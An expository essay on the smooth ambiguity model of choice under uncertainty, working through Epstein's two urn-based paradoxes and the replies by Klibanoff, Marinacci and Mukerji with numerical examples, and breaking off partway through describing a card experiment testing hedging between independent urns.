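# Epstein's paradox for the smooth ambiguity model, and the replies to it

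## The smooth ambiguity model and the separation it claims

The smooth ambiguity model is an economic theory of how people choose when they do not know the probabilities they face. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) introduced it in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, and economists who study asset prices soon adopted it. Much of its appeal is that one part of its formula represents how much uncertainty about the probabilities a person perceives, and a separate part represents how much the person minds that uncertainty. In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Larry Epstein (2010) used two thought experiments with urns to argue that the model has poor foundations and that economists cannot use this separation as they want to.

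Decision theorists speak of risk when a person knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as at a roulette table, and of ambiguity when the person is uncertain what those probabilities are. Someone buying shares or insuring a house against a changing climate is closer to facing ambiguity.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The original urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red. Epstein shrinks it to three, which makes the arithmetic easier and changes nothing else. One ball is red. The other two are blue or green, in a mix that nobody reveals. Someone draws a ball, and the bettor has four possible bets on its colour:

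| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Pays nothing if the ball is |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | red | blue or green |
| f2 | blue | red or green |
| f3 | red or green | blue |
| f4 | blue or green | red |

Most people choose f1 over f2, and most choose f4 over f3. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) gives the widely accepted reason, which is that people prefer the bet whose chance of winning they know. The chance of winning is known to be 1/3 for f1 but could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for f2. It is known to be 2/3 for f4 but could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1 for f3.

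No probability distribution over the three colours fits these preferences. Suppose the bettor assigns probabilities r, b and g. Preferring f1 to f2 means r is greater than b. Preferring f4 to f3 means b + g is greater than r + g, so b is greater than r. Adjusting the utility of money does not help, since every bet has the same two prizes.

The axiom at issue is the "Sure-thing Principle" of the statistician Leonard Savage. As Ellsberg states it, a choice between two bets must not depend on what they pay in an event where they pay the same. If the ball is green, f1 and f2 both pay nothing. Raising that common payment to $100 turns f1 into f3 and f2 into f4, so anyone who prefers f1 to f2 should prefer f3 to f4. Ellsberg argued that many people break the rule on purpose and stand by their choices after thinking them over. Savage also broke it when Ellsberg presented him with such choices.

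### The formula

In the smooth model a person ranks bets by the number

V(f) = ∫ φ( ∫ u(f) dp ) dμ(p)

Here f is an ordinary act, meaning a bet whose payoff depends on the observed state, such as the colour of the drawn ball. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

The function u gives the utility of each prize, and its shape describes the person's attitude to risk, as in textbook expected utility theory. The inner integral is the bet's expected utility if a given probability distribution p over the colours is the true one. With only two prizes, we can set the utility of winning to 1 and of losing to 0, so that the expected utility is the chance of winning.

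The belief μ assigns a weight to each candidate p and represents perceived ambiguity, the person's own uncertainty about the probabilities. An event is ambiguous only if its probability differs across the candidates. Red has a chance of 1/3 however the blue and green balls divide, so a bet on red carries no ambiguity even for someone who knows nothing about the rest of the urn.

The last component, φ, is an increasing function that transforms each possible expected utility before μ averages them. Its curvature represents the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the two layers of averaging merge into one, so the person maximises expected utility using the average distribution and cannot make Ellsberg's choices.

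Now let φ be concave, so that it flattens out as it rises. For example, suppose φ(x) = √x and a bettor thinks the urn is equally likely to hold zero, one or two blue balls.

| Blue balls | Belief μ | Chance red wins | √ of that | Chance blue wins | √ of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 2/3 | 0.816 |
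| Average | | 1/3 | **0.577** | 1/3 | **0.465** |

Both bets have an average chance of 1/3, yet red is worth 0.577 and blue 0.465. The gap comes from the lopsided effect of good and bad news. Compared with an urn holding one blue ball, an urn with two raises the square root by 0.239, and an urn with none lowers it by 0.577. Equal steps up and down in the chance of winning do not cancel. This holds for any concave φ: the average of the transformed values never exceeds the transformed average, so spreading out the possible expected utilities around the same mean can only make a bet worse. (It is the textbook argument for why a concave utility of money produces risk aversion, moved up one level.)

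Squaring 0.465 gives about 0.216, the known chance of winning that the bettor would accept in exchange for the bet on blue. The other pair of bets also matches Ellsberg's finding, with values of 0.816 for blue-or-green and 0.798 for red-or-green.

### The rival: maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, accommodated these choices before the smooth model did. In this model, a person has a set of probability distributions and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set consists of the three possible urns, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue 0, while a bet on blue-or-green is worth 2/3 and a bet on red-or-green 1/3, so Ellsberg's choices follow. Because the model has no μ or φ, the urn without blue balls alone determines the value of the blue bet, however unlikely the bettor thinks that urn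 is.

Klibanoff and his co-authors treat maxmin as the limit of their own model when ambiguity aversion grows without bound. The example illustrates this if φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α replaces the square root, where a larger α means more aversion. The bettor would then accept a known chance of 0.297 in place of the bet on blue at α = 1, 0.106 at α = 10 and 0.011 at α = 100.

In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, the working paper behind the 2005 article, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) argue at length that the set of distributions in the maxmin model combines belief and attitude. A person with a larger set acts more cautiously, but the larger set could reflect either less knowledge or more timidity. If a maxmin bettor would swap the bet on blue for a known chance of 0.216, the lowest chance of blue in that bettor's set must be 0.216. No urn with three balls has that share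 of blue, so the set isn't a list of possible urns.

A defender of maxmin can insist that the set contains exactly the distributions the person thinks possible. The working paper's answer is that, on this reading, everyone has the same extreme attitude to ambiguity, so an economist cannot study people who differ in ambiguity aversion or tell whether a result would hold if that aversion were milder.

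Epstein counters that the extra flexibility requires the smooth model to add a function φ and a distribution over the set of distributions that maxmin already uses. He argues that a theorist who adds these ought to be able to say what they mean.

### Bets on the probabilities themselves

To find out a person's μ and φ, the 2005 paper introduces another kind of bet, the second-order act, whose payoff depends on which probability distribution over the states is the true one. In the urn example, such a bet might pay $100 if the urn holds two blue balls and nothing otherwise. Someone settles it by emptying the urn and counting the balls.

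Such bets are rare outside the laboratory. As Epstein remarks, buying a share is a bet on its returns, not on which law generates them. The working paper suggests substitutes, such as a bet on which of several disagreeing experts is best informed.

With both kinds of bet available, Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms, which the published article calls assumptions:

- Among lotteries with known probabilities, people maximise expected utility. Their choices there reveal u.
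- Among second-order acts, people maximise *subjective* expected utility. They have one belief μ about which distribution is true, and a utility function v for prizes that hang on that question. Their choices there reveal μ and v.
- People value an ordinary act as they would value a matching second-order act. Under each distribution, the matching act pays the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as playing the original bet at those known odds.

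An example in dollars illustrates the third. Suppose the bettor is neutral towards risk, with u(x) = x/100 and v(x) = √(x/100). At known odds, a bet on blue is worth $0 if the urn has no blue balls, $33.33 if it has one and $66.67 if it has two. The bettor therefore treats "$100 if blue" as a second-order act paying those three sums. Averaging v over them gives 0.465 again, which corresponds to $21.59 for certain. The bet on red is worth $33.33, almost $12 more, because its odds are known.

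The function φ is v composed with the inverse of u, so it converts a utility back into money and then applies v. It is concave exactly when v is more concave than u, meaning that the person is more cautious about which distribution is true than about the spin of a fair wheel.

The axiom about second-order acts is the most important of the three. If the colours are the only states in the model, it implies that a person who makes Ellsberg's choices over colours will never make them over compositions. This is why Epstein's first thought experiment consists of bets on composition. The working paper suggests that something weaker than expected utility might be enough, though the formula would be less simple. Dropping second-order acts altogether is harder, because choices among ordinary acts do not in general determine μ and φ.

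### Two meanings of "separation"

In their 2005 article, Klibanoff and colleagues treat ambiguity as part of a person's beliefs and ambiguity attitude as part of their tastes. This separation can mean two things, and much of the dispute is about which of them the model achieves.

One is a comparison between people. Two bettors face the same urn and hold the same μ, but the first has φ(x) = √x and the second has φ(x) = x^(1/4), the square root of √x. The first would swap the bet on blue for a known chance of 0.216, the second for 0.095. By a theorem of the model, if A and B have the same u and the same beliefs, A is more ambiguity averse than B exactly when A's φ is an increasing concave function of B's.

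The other comparison involves one person in two settings. The bettor keeps φ(x) = √x but faces a new urn and feels much surer about it, so only μ changes. The new μ puts a weight of 0.8 on one blue ball and 0.1 each on none and two. The average chance of blue is still 1/3, but the bet is now worth 0.544, the same as a known chance of 0.295.

Applied economists want this second comparison, since it would let them measure φ in one place and use it in another. Several finance papers from around 2008 and 2009 set φ(t) = t^(1−α)/(1−α), worked out from Ellsberg-style choices which values of α look reasonable, and carried those values into models of the stock market. (The square root is the case α = 1/2, up to a constant factor.)

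Epstein accepts the comparison between people but rejects the one across settings, along with the calibration that depends on it. The distinction seems right, because a theorem about two people with the same μ cannot show that one person's φ stays the same when μ changes. The working paper gets that stability from a further axiom, which requires u and v to remain the same whichever distributions the person considers possible. It defends the axiom by analogy with economists' existing assumption that people carry their attitude to risk from one situation to another. The axiom is reasonable, but it is still an assumption. A plausible pair of choices that contradicted it would seriously undermine it, and Epstein claims to have found one.

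### The order of events

All four main papers appeared in *Econometrica*. The model was published in November 2005 and Epstein's critique in November 2010. The title of an earlier version of the critique referred to three paradoxes, but the published version has two thought experiments and responds to a 2009 draft of the reply. The finished reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2012), appeared in May 2012. It denies that either experiment poses a paradox and defends both the separation and the calibration. *Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo, 2014), published in September 2014, examines more generally which probability distributions a person's choices show they consider possible, and whether that set stays the same when their ambiguity aversion rises or falls.

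## Bets on how the urn was filled: the first thought experiment

Epstein's first experiment adds a second urn to Ellsberg's. This construction urn holds three balls, each with a label. One ball has the label r, and the other two have b or g, in a mix that nobody reveals. Someone draws a ball, and its label decides what goes into the colour urn:

| Label drawn | Contents of the colour urn |
|---|---|
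| r | one red, one blue, one green |
| b | one red, two blue |
| g | one red, two green |

Someone then draws a ball from the colour urn. Before either draw, the bettor can choose among the old bets on its colour, f1 to f4, and among four new bets on the label:

| Bet | Pays $100 if the label is | Pays nothing if the label is |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | r | b or g |
| F2 | b | r or g |
| F3 | r or g | b |
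| F4 | b or g | r |

Because each label goes with one composition of the colour urn, these are also bets on how that urn was filled. The construction urn is Ellsberg's urn with letters in place of colours, so Epstein expects people to make the same choices, F1 over F2 and F4 over F3.

If the colours are the only states in the model, a person who follows the smooth model cannot choose this way. F1 to F4 are then second-order acts, which the model ranks by expected utility. With only two prizes, it ranks them by their probability of winning under μ, whatever the curvature of φ. Preferring F1 to F2 requires μ(r) > μ(b). Preferring F4 to F3 requires μ(b) + μ(g) > μ(r) + μ(g), so μ(b) > μ(r), which contradicts the first inequality. Yet the same person makes Ellsberg's choices over colours if φ is concave and μ(b) = μ(g).

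In *Three Paradoxes for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, the May draft of the critique, Epstein (2010) explains why this combination looks odd. If people avoid the bet on blue because they dislike not knowing the urn's composition, that dislike should also appear when they bet directly on the composition.

The published article adds that if the two urns did deserve different treatment, the difference should go the other way. The bettor is told nothing about how many balls are labelled b, so the chance of b could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The bettor knows more about blue. There is a 1/3 chance of drawing r, and if r is drawn, blue has a 1/3 chance, so however the construction urn is filled, the overall chance of blue is at least 1/9 and, by the same arithmetic, at most 5/9. A bettor who dislikes unknown odds should be at least as wary of b as of blue, but the model allows the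 Ellsberg pattern only for blue.

Epstein argues that this problem matters even though almost nobody outside a laboratory bets on the composition of anything. He uses a test from Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, under which refuting a simplifying assumption matters when the assumption is crucial to what the model explains. The smooth model explains caution about ordinary bets by how people treat uncertainty about the true distribution, so an axiom about that treatment is hard to dismiss as a side issue.

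### The same belief before and after the news

Epstein's next step concerns the separation between belief and attitude. Suppose the construction urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r and 60 labelled b or g. Call this scenario I. In scenario II the bettor also learns that there are at least 20 balls labelled b and at least 20 labelled g. Epstein proposes four reactions that seem sensible:

- In each scenario, a bet on b is exactly as good as a bet on g.
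- A bet on r is worth the same sum for certain in both scenarios.
- In each scenario, a bet on red is better than a bet on blue.
- A bet on blue is worth more in scenario II, where the bettor knows more.

The person is the same in both scenarios, so u and φ should be the same too, and only μ can change with the news. With the colours as states, μ consists of three numbers. The first reaction implies that μ(b) equals μ(g) in each scenario. The second implies that μ(r) is the same in both scenarios, because with u and φ fixed, the value of a bet on r depends only on μ(r). Since the three numbers sum to 1, μ(b) and μ(g) must also be the same in both scenarios. The bet on blue then has the same value in both, which contradicts the fourth reaction.

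The published article says that both beliefs are uniform, with 1/3 on each label. The four reactions don't imply uniformity, and the argument works without it. A belief that puts 0.4 on r and 0.3 on each of the other two labels would also work, provided it is the same before and after the news.

Epstein notes that a modeller can still fit the four reactions by keeping μ fixed and letting φ differ between the two scenarios. But then φ changes because of what the bettor has learned, which μ is supposed to represent, and economists would no longer be justified in calibrating φ.

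### States that are pairs of draws

Klibanoff and colleagues accept the four reactions and the Ellsberg pattern in F1 to F4, but they dispute the list of states. The bettor knows that exactly one label in three is r, and that knowledge ought to rule something out. But with the three colours as states, all three compositions of the colour urn are still possible, because each label could still come up. The model cannot express what the bettor knows about the labels, so the bettor's beliefs cannot respond to it.

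They fix this by defining a state as a pair of draws, a label and a colour. Each candidate distribution then gives the chance of every pair, and the contents of the construction urn determine those chances. For convenience, they put six balls in that urn, two of them labelled r. There are five ways to divide the other four between b and g, so there are five candidate distributions instead of three.

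The change turns F1 to F4 from second-order acts into ordinary acts, because a bet on the label now depends on an observed draw. The model therefore applies φ to them as it does to bets on colour. The second-order acts are now bets on the contents of the construction urn, such as "it holds four balls labelled b".

Take φ(x) = √x again and suppose that the bettor believes equally in the five compositions. If four balls have the label b, the chance of blue is 1/3 × 1/3 (by way of r) plus 2/3 × 2/3 (by way of b), or 5/9. The other rows follow in the same way:

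| Balls labelled r, b, g | Chance of blue | √ of that | Chance of label b | √ of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 0 | 5/9 | 0.745 | 2/3 | 0.816 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4/9 | 0.667 | 1/2 | 0.707 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2/9 | 0.471 | 1/6 | 0.408 |
| 2, 0, 4 | 1/9 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all five | 1/3 | **0.559** | 1/3 | **0.502** |
| Average of the middle three | 1/3 | **0.572** | 1/3 | **0.564** |

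The bettor makes Ellsberg's choices with both urns. Red and r both have a chance of 1/3 in every row, so a bet on either is worth 0.577, more than a bet on blue (0.559) or b (0.502). Adding green or g to each bet reverses the preference. "Blue or green" is worth 0.816 and "red or green" 0.811, while "b or g" is worth 0.816 and "r or g" 0.803.

The asymmetry is also now in the direction Epstein wanted. Relabelling one ball from g to b raises the chance of b by 1/6 but the chance of blue by only 1/9, so the possible chances of b are more spread out around the same average, which a concave φ penalises more heavily.

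In the six-ball version, the bettor then learns that at least one ball is labeled b and at least one is labeled g. That rules out the first and last rows. The remaining three keep their relative weights, so each now has a belief of 1/3. Blue rises from 0.559 to 0.572, b rises from 0.502 to 0.564, and r and red stay at 0.577. All four of Epstein's reactions hold, and only μ has changed.

Klibanoff and colleagues show that any strictly concave φ gives the same rankings if the bettor considers each composition as likely as the one with b and g swapped, so the result doesn't depend on the square root or on equal beliefs. They apply the same remedy to a variation in which someone announces the make-up of the construction urn, a case that matters more for Epstein's second experiment.

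This solution took shape gradually. The authors say that an earlier version of the reply gave the construction less prominence. They credit Ben Polak, an anonymous referee and Robert Nau with stressing the need for a more detailed treatment and working out many of the details. (Nau had written an unpublished comment on Epstein's draft in 2010.)

Epstein's draft had already described a way to fit both urns, using a related model by Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul and a suggestion from Wolfgang Pesendorfer. The method numbers the balls in each urn so that red and r are number 1. It then puts the labels of balls 2 and 3 of the construction urn in the outer layer of the formula and the numbers of the two drawn balls in the inner layer. Epstein objected that this requires the person to rank bets on ball numbers, which are an artefact of the modelling. The five-row table also has the make-up of the construction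 urn in the outer layer and the draws in the inner layer, but it doesn't use ball numbers.

### Bets on composition against a known chance

Epstein says the model imposes ambiguity neutrality on the construction urn. Klibanoff and colleagues answer this separately by comparing a second-order bet with a lottery at known odds instead of with another second-order bet.

The definition of an ambiguous event comes from Ellsberg's other experiment, with two colours. People would rather bet on either colour from an urn with 50 balls of each than on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix. For any event, there is a known chance of winning that a person finds as good as a bet on the event, and another that the person finds as good as a bet against it. The event is unambiguous if these two chances add up to one, and ambiguous if they don't.

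Suppose a person assigns probability 1/2 to a second-order event, and φ(x) = √x. A bet on the event is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, the same as a known chance of 1/4, since √¼ = ½. The bet against it is also worth a known chance of 1/4. The two chances add up to 1/2, which is less than 1, so the event is ambiguous and the person is averse to betting on either side.

The same thing happens whenever the belief in a second-order event lies strictly between 0 and 1, as long as φ is curved somewhere. Klibanoff and colleagues derive from this that an ordinary event is ambiguous exactly when some second-order event about its probability is ambiguous. In the five-row table, blue is ambiguous, and so is the event "the chance of blue exceeds 1/3", which has a belief of 2/5. A bet on that event is worth the same as a known 0.16 chance of winning, and a bet against it the same as a known 0.36 chance. Red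 has the same chance in every row, so the bettor is certain whether any such statement about red is true.

In the 2011 working-paper version of the reply, Klibanoff and colleagues also prove that if φ is concave, a person is strictly averse to ambiguity in ordinary acts exactly when φ is strictly concave, and that the same is true for second-order acts. So a person in this model cannot be averse to ambiguity in bets on colours but indifferent to it in bets on compositions.

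I think this settles the objection to the word "neutrality", but it doesn't by itself explain the preferences among F1 to F4. In the three-colour state space, with a belief of 1/3 in each label, a bet on b is worth 1/3, the same as a known chance of 1/9. A bet on r is worth the same, although the bettor knows that the chance of r is 1/3. Because the model discounts known and unknown odds equally, the bettor has no reason to prefer F1 to F2. Only the full state space, in which r is worth its known chance, produces the preference. I also think the absurd value of r is better evidence that three colours are too few states for this experiment than any general principle would be.

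### Could any choice refute the axiom?

Epstein anticipated the reply that enlarges the state space. His published critique considers states that pair a colour with a composition or, equivalently, with a label, and rejects them. Suppose there is no physical construction urn, and the bettor merely imagines one as a theory of how the colour urn was filled. The bettor might still make the Ellsberg choices over compositions. If the modeller can always respond by declaring compositions to be ordinary states, then no behaviour could count against expected utility over second-order acts. Epstein argues that a falsifiable axiom must fail somewhere, and that there is no obvious reason why it should not fail here. He also does not see why the conclusion should change if the construction urn physically exists.

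Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a model may have implications that nobody can test in some settings. They say that choices among second-order acts can be tested when there are two physical urns. In the five-row model, for example, someone could empty the construction urn and settle bets on what it held. A person who preferred "four b" to "three b", but also preferred "three b or two b" to "four b or two b", would refute the axiom.

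They also make the same charge against Epstein's argument, which relies on exactly one of the construction urn's balls being an r. If that urn exists only in the bettor's head, then so does this fact, and nobody can observe it either. This is fair, though it mostly shows that the imaginary urn is a poor test case for both sides.

Their most useful answer is a rule for specifying the states before observing any choices. The rule, from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), requires states detailed enough to cover both the information a person may act on and whatever determines the payoffs. Fixing these states also fixes the second-order states, which must be the probability distributions over them, so the modeller cannot add another layer just because the observed choices contradict the model.

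### One level up

Under this rule, expected utility governs bets on the contents of the construction urn, so Epstein's experiment could be repeated with those bets. Epstein suggests in the draft that a new thought experiment could start from the enlarged state space and contradict the model again, forcing a still larger space, "and so on ad infinitum". The published article omits this passage and relies on the argument about falsifiability.

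Neither article works through this case, but the following analysis suggests how it would go. A third urn would hold six balls, two labelled s and four labelled t or v in an unknown mix. Drawing s puts two r, two b and two g balls into the construction urn, drawing t puts in two r and four b, and drawing v puts in two r and four g. People who behave as Ellsberg found will prefer a bet on s to a bet on t, and a bet on "t or v" to a bet on "s or v". The model with pairs of draws cannot produce those choices, for the same reason as before.

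Marschak and Radner's rule applies again. The bettor knows that a third of the labels in the new urn are s, so a state must now be a triple of draws, and μ must range over the contents of the third urn. If the bettor considers its five possible mixes equally likely, s is worth 0.577 and t is worth 0.502, the same values as r and b. The model can produce the Ellsberg pattern with all three urns.

So the argument returns, and the same reply answers it each time. The regress stops at the last urn the experimenter has said anything about, so it never affects the description of an actual experiment. It bothers me how well the rule protects the axiom. Epstein's pattern needs one composition with known odds to compare with others whose odds are unknown. But telling the bettor those odds is giving information, and under the rule, the axiom then no longer applies to the bets. The axiom can still fail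 in other ways, as in the example with "four b" and "three b", but when the bettor's knowledge of the odds comes from the experimenter, it can't fail in the way Ellsberg made familiar.

The rule is also much easier to follow in a laboratory, where the experimenter has written the instructions, than in a market, where nobody knows what investors have heard about how returns arise. The choice of states affects the measurement of φ. The bettor in the five-row table would swap the bet on blue for a known 0.312 chance of winning. An economist who observed this but assumed the three-colour state space, with equal belief in the three compositions, would estimate the bettor's φ as about x^0.87 instead of √x, and would wrongly conclude that a rather cautious person has hardly any aversion to ambiguity.

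## Mixing bets on two independent urns: the second thought experiment

All the bets in Epstein's second experiment are on colours, the kind of bet economists want the model for. The experiment involves no construction urn or second-order acts. The issue is whether a person gains anything by tossing a coin to choose between two of the bets.

Two urns each hold 50 balls, all red or blue, in a mix that nobody reveals. The people who filled them live on opposite sides of the planet and have never been in contact, so learning the contents of one urn would not help anyone guess the contents of the other. Someone draws a ball from each urn and then, if the bet calls for it, tosses a fair coin. Epstein reuses the names f1 and f2 for two new bets:

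| Bet | Wins the prize if |
|---|---|
| f1 | the ball from urn 1 is red |
| f2 | the ball from urn 2 is red |
| Mixture | the coin picks f1 or f2, and that bet wins |
| g1 | the coin picks "red from urn 1" or "blue from urn 1", and that bet wins |
| g2 | the coin picks "red from urn 2" or "blue from urn 1", and that bet wins |

Epstein expects an ambiguity-averse person to find f1, f2 and the mixture equally good. Nothing distinguishes the two urns, so f1 and f2 should be worth the same. Tossing a coin to choose between two bets helps when one does well exactly when the other does badly, as with bets on red and blue from the same urn, but the compositions of these two urns are unrelated.

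He also expects the person to prefer g1 to g2. The coin makes the chance of winning g1 exactly 1/2, whatever urn 1 holds. The chance of winning g2 is above 1/2 if urn 2 has more red balls than urn 1, and below 1/2 if it has fewer.

Maxmin expected utility can produce all of these rankings. The smooth model with a concave φ cannot.

### Why the smooth model cannot produce both rankings

Suppose φ is concave and the bettor finds f1, f2 and the mixture equally good, whatever the winning and losing prizes are. Epstein proves (Proposition 3.1) that the bettor must then find g1 and g2 equally good too.

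In one of the proof's two main cases, the bettor is certain that both urns have the same share of red. Then g1 and g2 each have a 1/2 chance of winning under every distribution the bettor considers possible, so they are equally good.

Otherwise, the bettor gives some weight to distributions under which the shares differ. If φ isn't a straight line, it bends at some level of utility. We can choose the two prizes so that, under one of those distributions, one bet's expected utility is above that level and the other's is below it. The mixture's expected utility is halfway between the two, and because φ is concave and bends between them, its value at the halfway point exceeds the average of its values at the two ends. Under every other distribution, concavity makes the mixture's value at least as high as the corresponding average. Averaging with μ therefore makes the mixture strictly better than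 f1 and f2, which contradicts the starting assumption.

(The prizes have to vary because φ might be straight between the utilities of any one pair of prizes and bend somewhere else. If φ is straight everywhere, the bettor maximises expected utility, and indifference between f1 and f2 is enough to make g1 and g2 equally good.)

The result is related to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which two equally good bets remain equally good after a person mixes each with the same third bet. Here g1 is half f1 and half a bet on blue from urn 1, and g2 is half f2 and half the same bet on blue. Models of ambiguity have to relax this axiom somewhere, but with a strictly concave φ, it still holds for any two equally good bets whose mixture is no better than either. In his May 2010 draft, Epstein asks whether this leaves the smooth model "too close" to expected utility to describe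 behaviour under ambiguity.

That draft also proposed, in a third experiment, that if bets on two independent events are as good as known chances a and b, a bet on both events should be as good as a known chance of ab. It showed that maxmin can satisfy this condition, while the smooth model, under some technical assumptions, can do so only if φ is a straight line.

### The case for mixing

Klibanoff and colleagues agree that g1 is better than g2, but deny that an ambiguity-averse person would be indifferent to the mixture. The value of f1 depends on urn 1 alone and that of f2 on urn 2 alone, while the mixture depends on both urns, with half the exposure to each. They compare this to spreading money across independent risks.

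For example, suppose each urn has a red share of either 0.2 or 0.8, the bettor believes equally in the four combinations, and φ(x) = √x. The first four rows give the chance of winning each bet:

| Red share in urn 1 and urn 2 | f1 | f2 | Mixture | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
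| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Smooth value (average √)** | **0.671** | **0.671** | **0.689** | **0.707** | **0.689** |
| **Maxmin value (lowest chance)** | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.5** | **0.2** |

The smooth bettor values f1 as much as a known 0.45 chance of winning, and the mixture as much as a known chance of about 0.475. The mixture's whole gain over f1 comes from the two middle rows, where the urns differ and the mixture replaces a chance of 0.2 or 0.8 with one of 0.5. Those rows also account for the gap between g1 and g2, so the bettor prefers the mixture for the same reason that g1 is better than g2.

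The maxmin bettor judges each bet only by its worst row. The row in which both urns have few red balls is a worst row for f1, f2 and the mixture, and mixing doesn't help there. Klibanoff and colleagues compare this bettor to an infinitely risk-averse investor who sees no point in diversifying because all the investments could still fail at once.

Neither side takes the example further, but adding urns increases the contrast. With ten such urns and a mixture that picks one at random, the smooth value rises to 0.704, as good as a known chance of 0.495. The maxmin value is still 0.2, because all ten urns might be short of red balls, though the smooth bettor gives that case a probability of only 1 in 1,024. It is hard to see the maxmin value as ordinary caution. A modeller could leave that case out of the maxmin set, but then whether one urn could have a low red share would depend on the other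 nine, which is strange if the urns are unrelated.

If the bettor knows that the two urns have identical contents, only the first and last rows of the table remain. The mixture then has the same chance of winning as f1 in each row, so both are worth 0.671, and g1 and g2 are both worth 0.707. This case fits the reply's account, since the bettor no longer has a second source of ambiguity to spread the bet across.

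Klibanoff and colleagues prove more generally that any strictly concave φ makes the mixture better than f1 and f2, and g1 better than g2, if the bettor treats the urns alike, is unsure of their contents and considers every combination of the possible compositions. They also consider α-maxmin, a generalisation of maxmin that values a bet by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities. It never ranks the mixture above f1 and f2, and it ranks g1 above g2 only if the lowest expected utility gets more than half the weight.

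### Mixing when the odds are known

Epstein objects that the argument for mixing in the 2009 draft of the reply doesn't seem to need ambiguity. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each urn gets 10 or 40 red balls, and everybody knows this. The overall chance of winning is then 1/2 for f1, for f2 and for the mixture. Someone who follows reduction of compound lotteries, which treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall chances, is indifferent among them. Yet the mixture still evens out the possible chances of winning, so anyone who wants it for that reason should want it here too. Epstein considers non-reduction "arguably a mistake", whereas ambiguity aversion is at least reasonable.

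Epstein supports this with a variation on the first experiment. Suppose a bettor thinks the labels r, b and g are equally likely, and prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue. Someone who has inferred this belief from the bettor's choices then announces that it is correct, because the construction urn holds one ball of each label. He expects the announcement to leave u, φ and μ unchanged. The bettor would then still value red at 0.577 and blue at 0.465 (with φ(x) = √x), although both now have a known chance of 1/3. On this argument, ambiguity aversion in the smooth model involves mistakes about known probabilities.

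Klibanoff and colleagues answer with the full state space, in which μ concerns the contents of the construction urn. The announcement reveals those contents, so μ becomes degenerate, putting all its weight on one possibility. In their six-ball version, only the row with two balls of each label remains. Bets on red and blue are each worth 0.577, and the bettor reduces the two draws to a single chance, as expected utility requires. Klibanoff and colleagues answer the two-urn experiment the same way. If known coin tosses determine the urns' contents, there is only one candidate distribution, and all five bets are worth 0.707.

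The reply is more convincing here. Epstein's assumption that the announcement changes nothing is right for someone who maximises expected utility, because that person doesn't care how well founded a probability is, but an ambiguity-averse person does. An ambiguity-averse bettor who guessed that a third of the labels were b and then learns that this is correct has gained valuable information, even though the estimate hasn't changed.

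But the reply shows only what the model implies if a modeller puts known odds in the inner layer of the formula and the bettor's own guesses in the outer one. Whether people treat the two so differently is an empirical question. If they have the same trouble reducing both, the curvature of φ may reflect a general difficulty with two-stage uncertainty.

### Evidence on compound lotteries

Some versions of the model accept the link. Seo (2009), in *Ambiguity and Second-Order Belief*, derived the same formula from different axioms. His theory includes two-stage lotteries with known odds and leaves out second-order acts, and in it a person can be averse to ambiguity only by failing to reduce those lotteries. (A later foundation, by Tommaso Denti and Luciano Pomatto, uses ordinary acts alone.)

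Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, found evidence for such a link. People's attitudes to ambiguity were tightly associated with their attitudes to compound lotteries with known odds. One of the three main groups in his sample reduced compound lotteries and was neutral to ambiguity. The other two groups each showed a different association between the two attitudes.

Later results weaken the link. *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2019) cites a 2015 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido. In that experiment, ambiguity-neutral subjects often failed to reduce compound lotteries, and a significant proportion of the subjects who did reduce them were still sensitive to ambiguity. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found a much stronger association when the second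 layer of uncertainty was subjective than when its odds were known. Most subjects reduced known odds if the arithmetic was simple enough. The reply relies on roughly this behaviour, but Halevy's result makes it unsafe to assume that everyone behaves this way.

### A test with playing cards

Epstein wrote in 2010 that he knew of no evidence on whether people value mixing bets on independent urns. Cubitt and colleagues set out to provide some. One of them, Sujoy Mukerji, also co-developed the smooth model.

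The experimenters used decks of ten cards, five black and five red. Either one or four of the black cards were spades, and either one or four of the red cards were hearts. To set these numbers, they drew from an opaque bag of balls numbered 1 and 4, in proportions they did not reveal. In the "2-ball" condition they drew twice, putting the first ball back, so the numbers of spades and hearts were independent. In the "1-ball" condition they drew once and used the result for both numbers. Mixing then offers no hedge, as with identical urns, so this condition controls for other reasons to like or dislike a mixed bet, such as a taste for rolling dice.

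In place of f1 and f2, the experimenters used two bets, one paying €20 on a spade and the other €20 on a heart. A die roll replaced the coin. The experimenters measured what each bet was worth to a subject, to within five cents, by offering choices between the bet and a series of sure sums.

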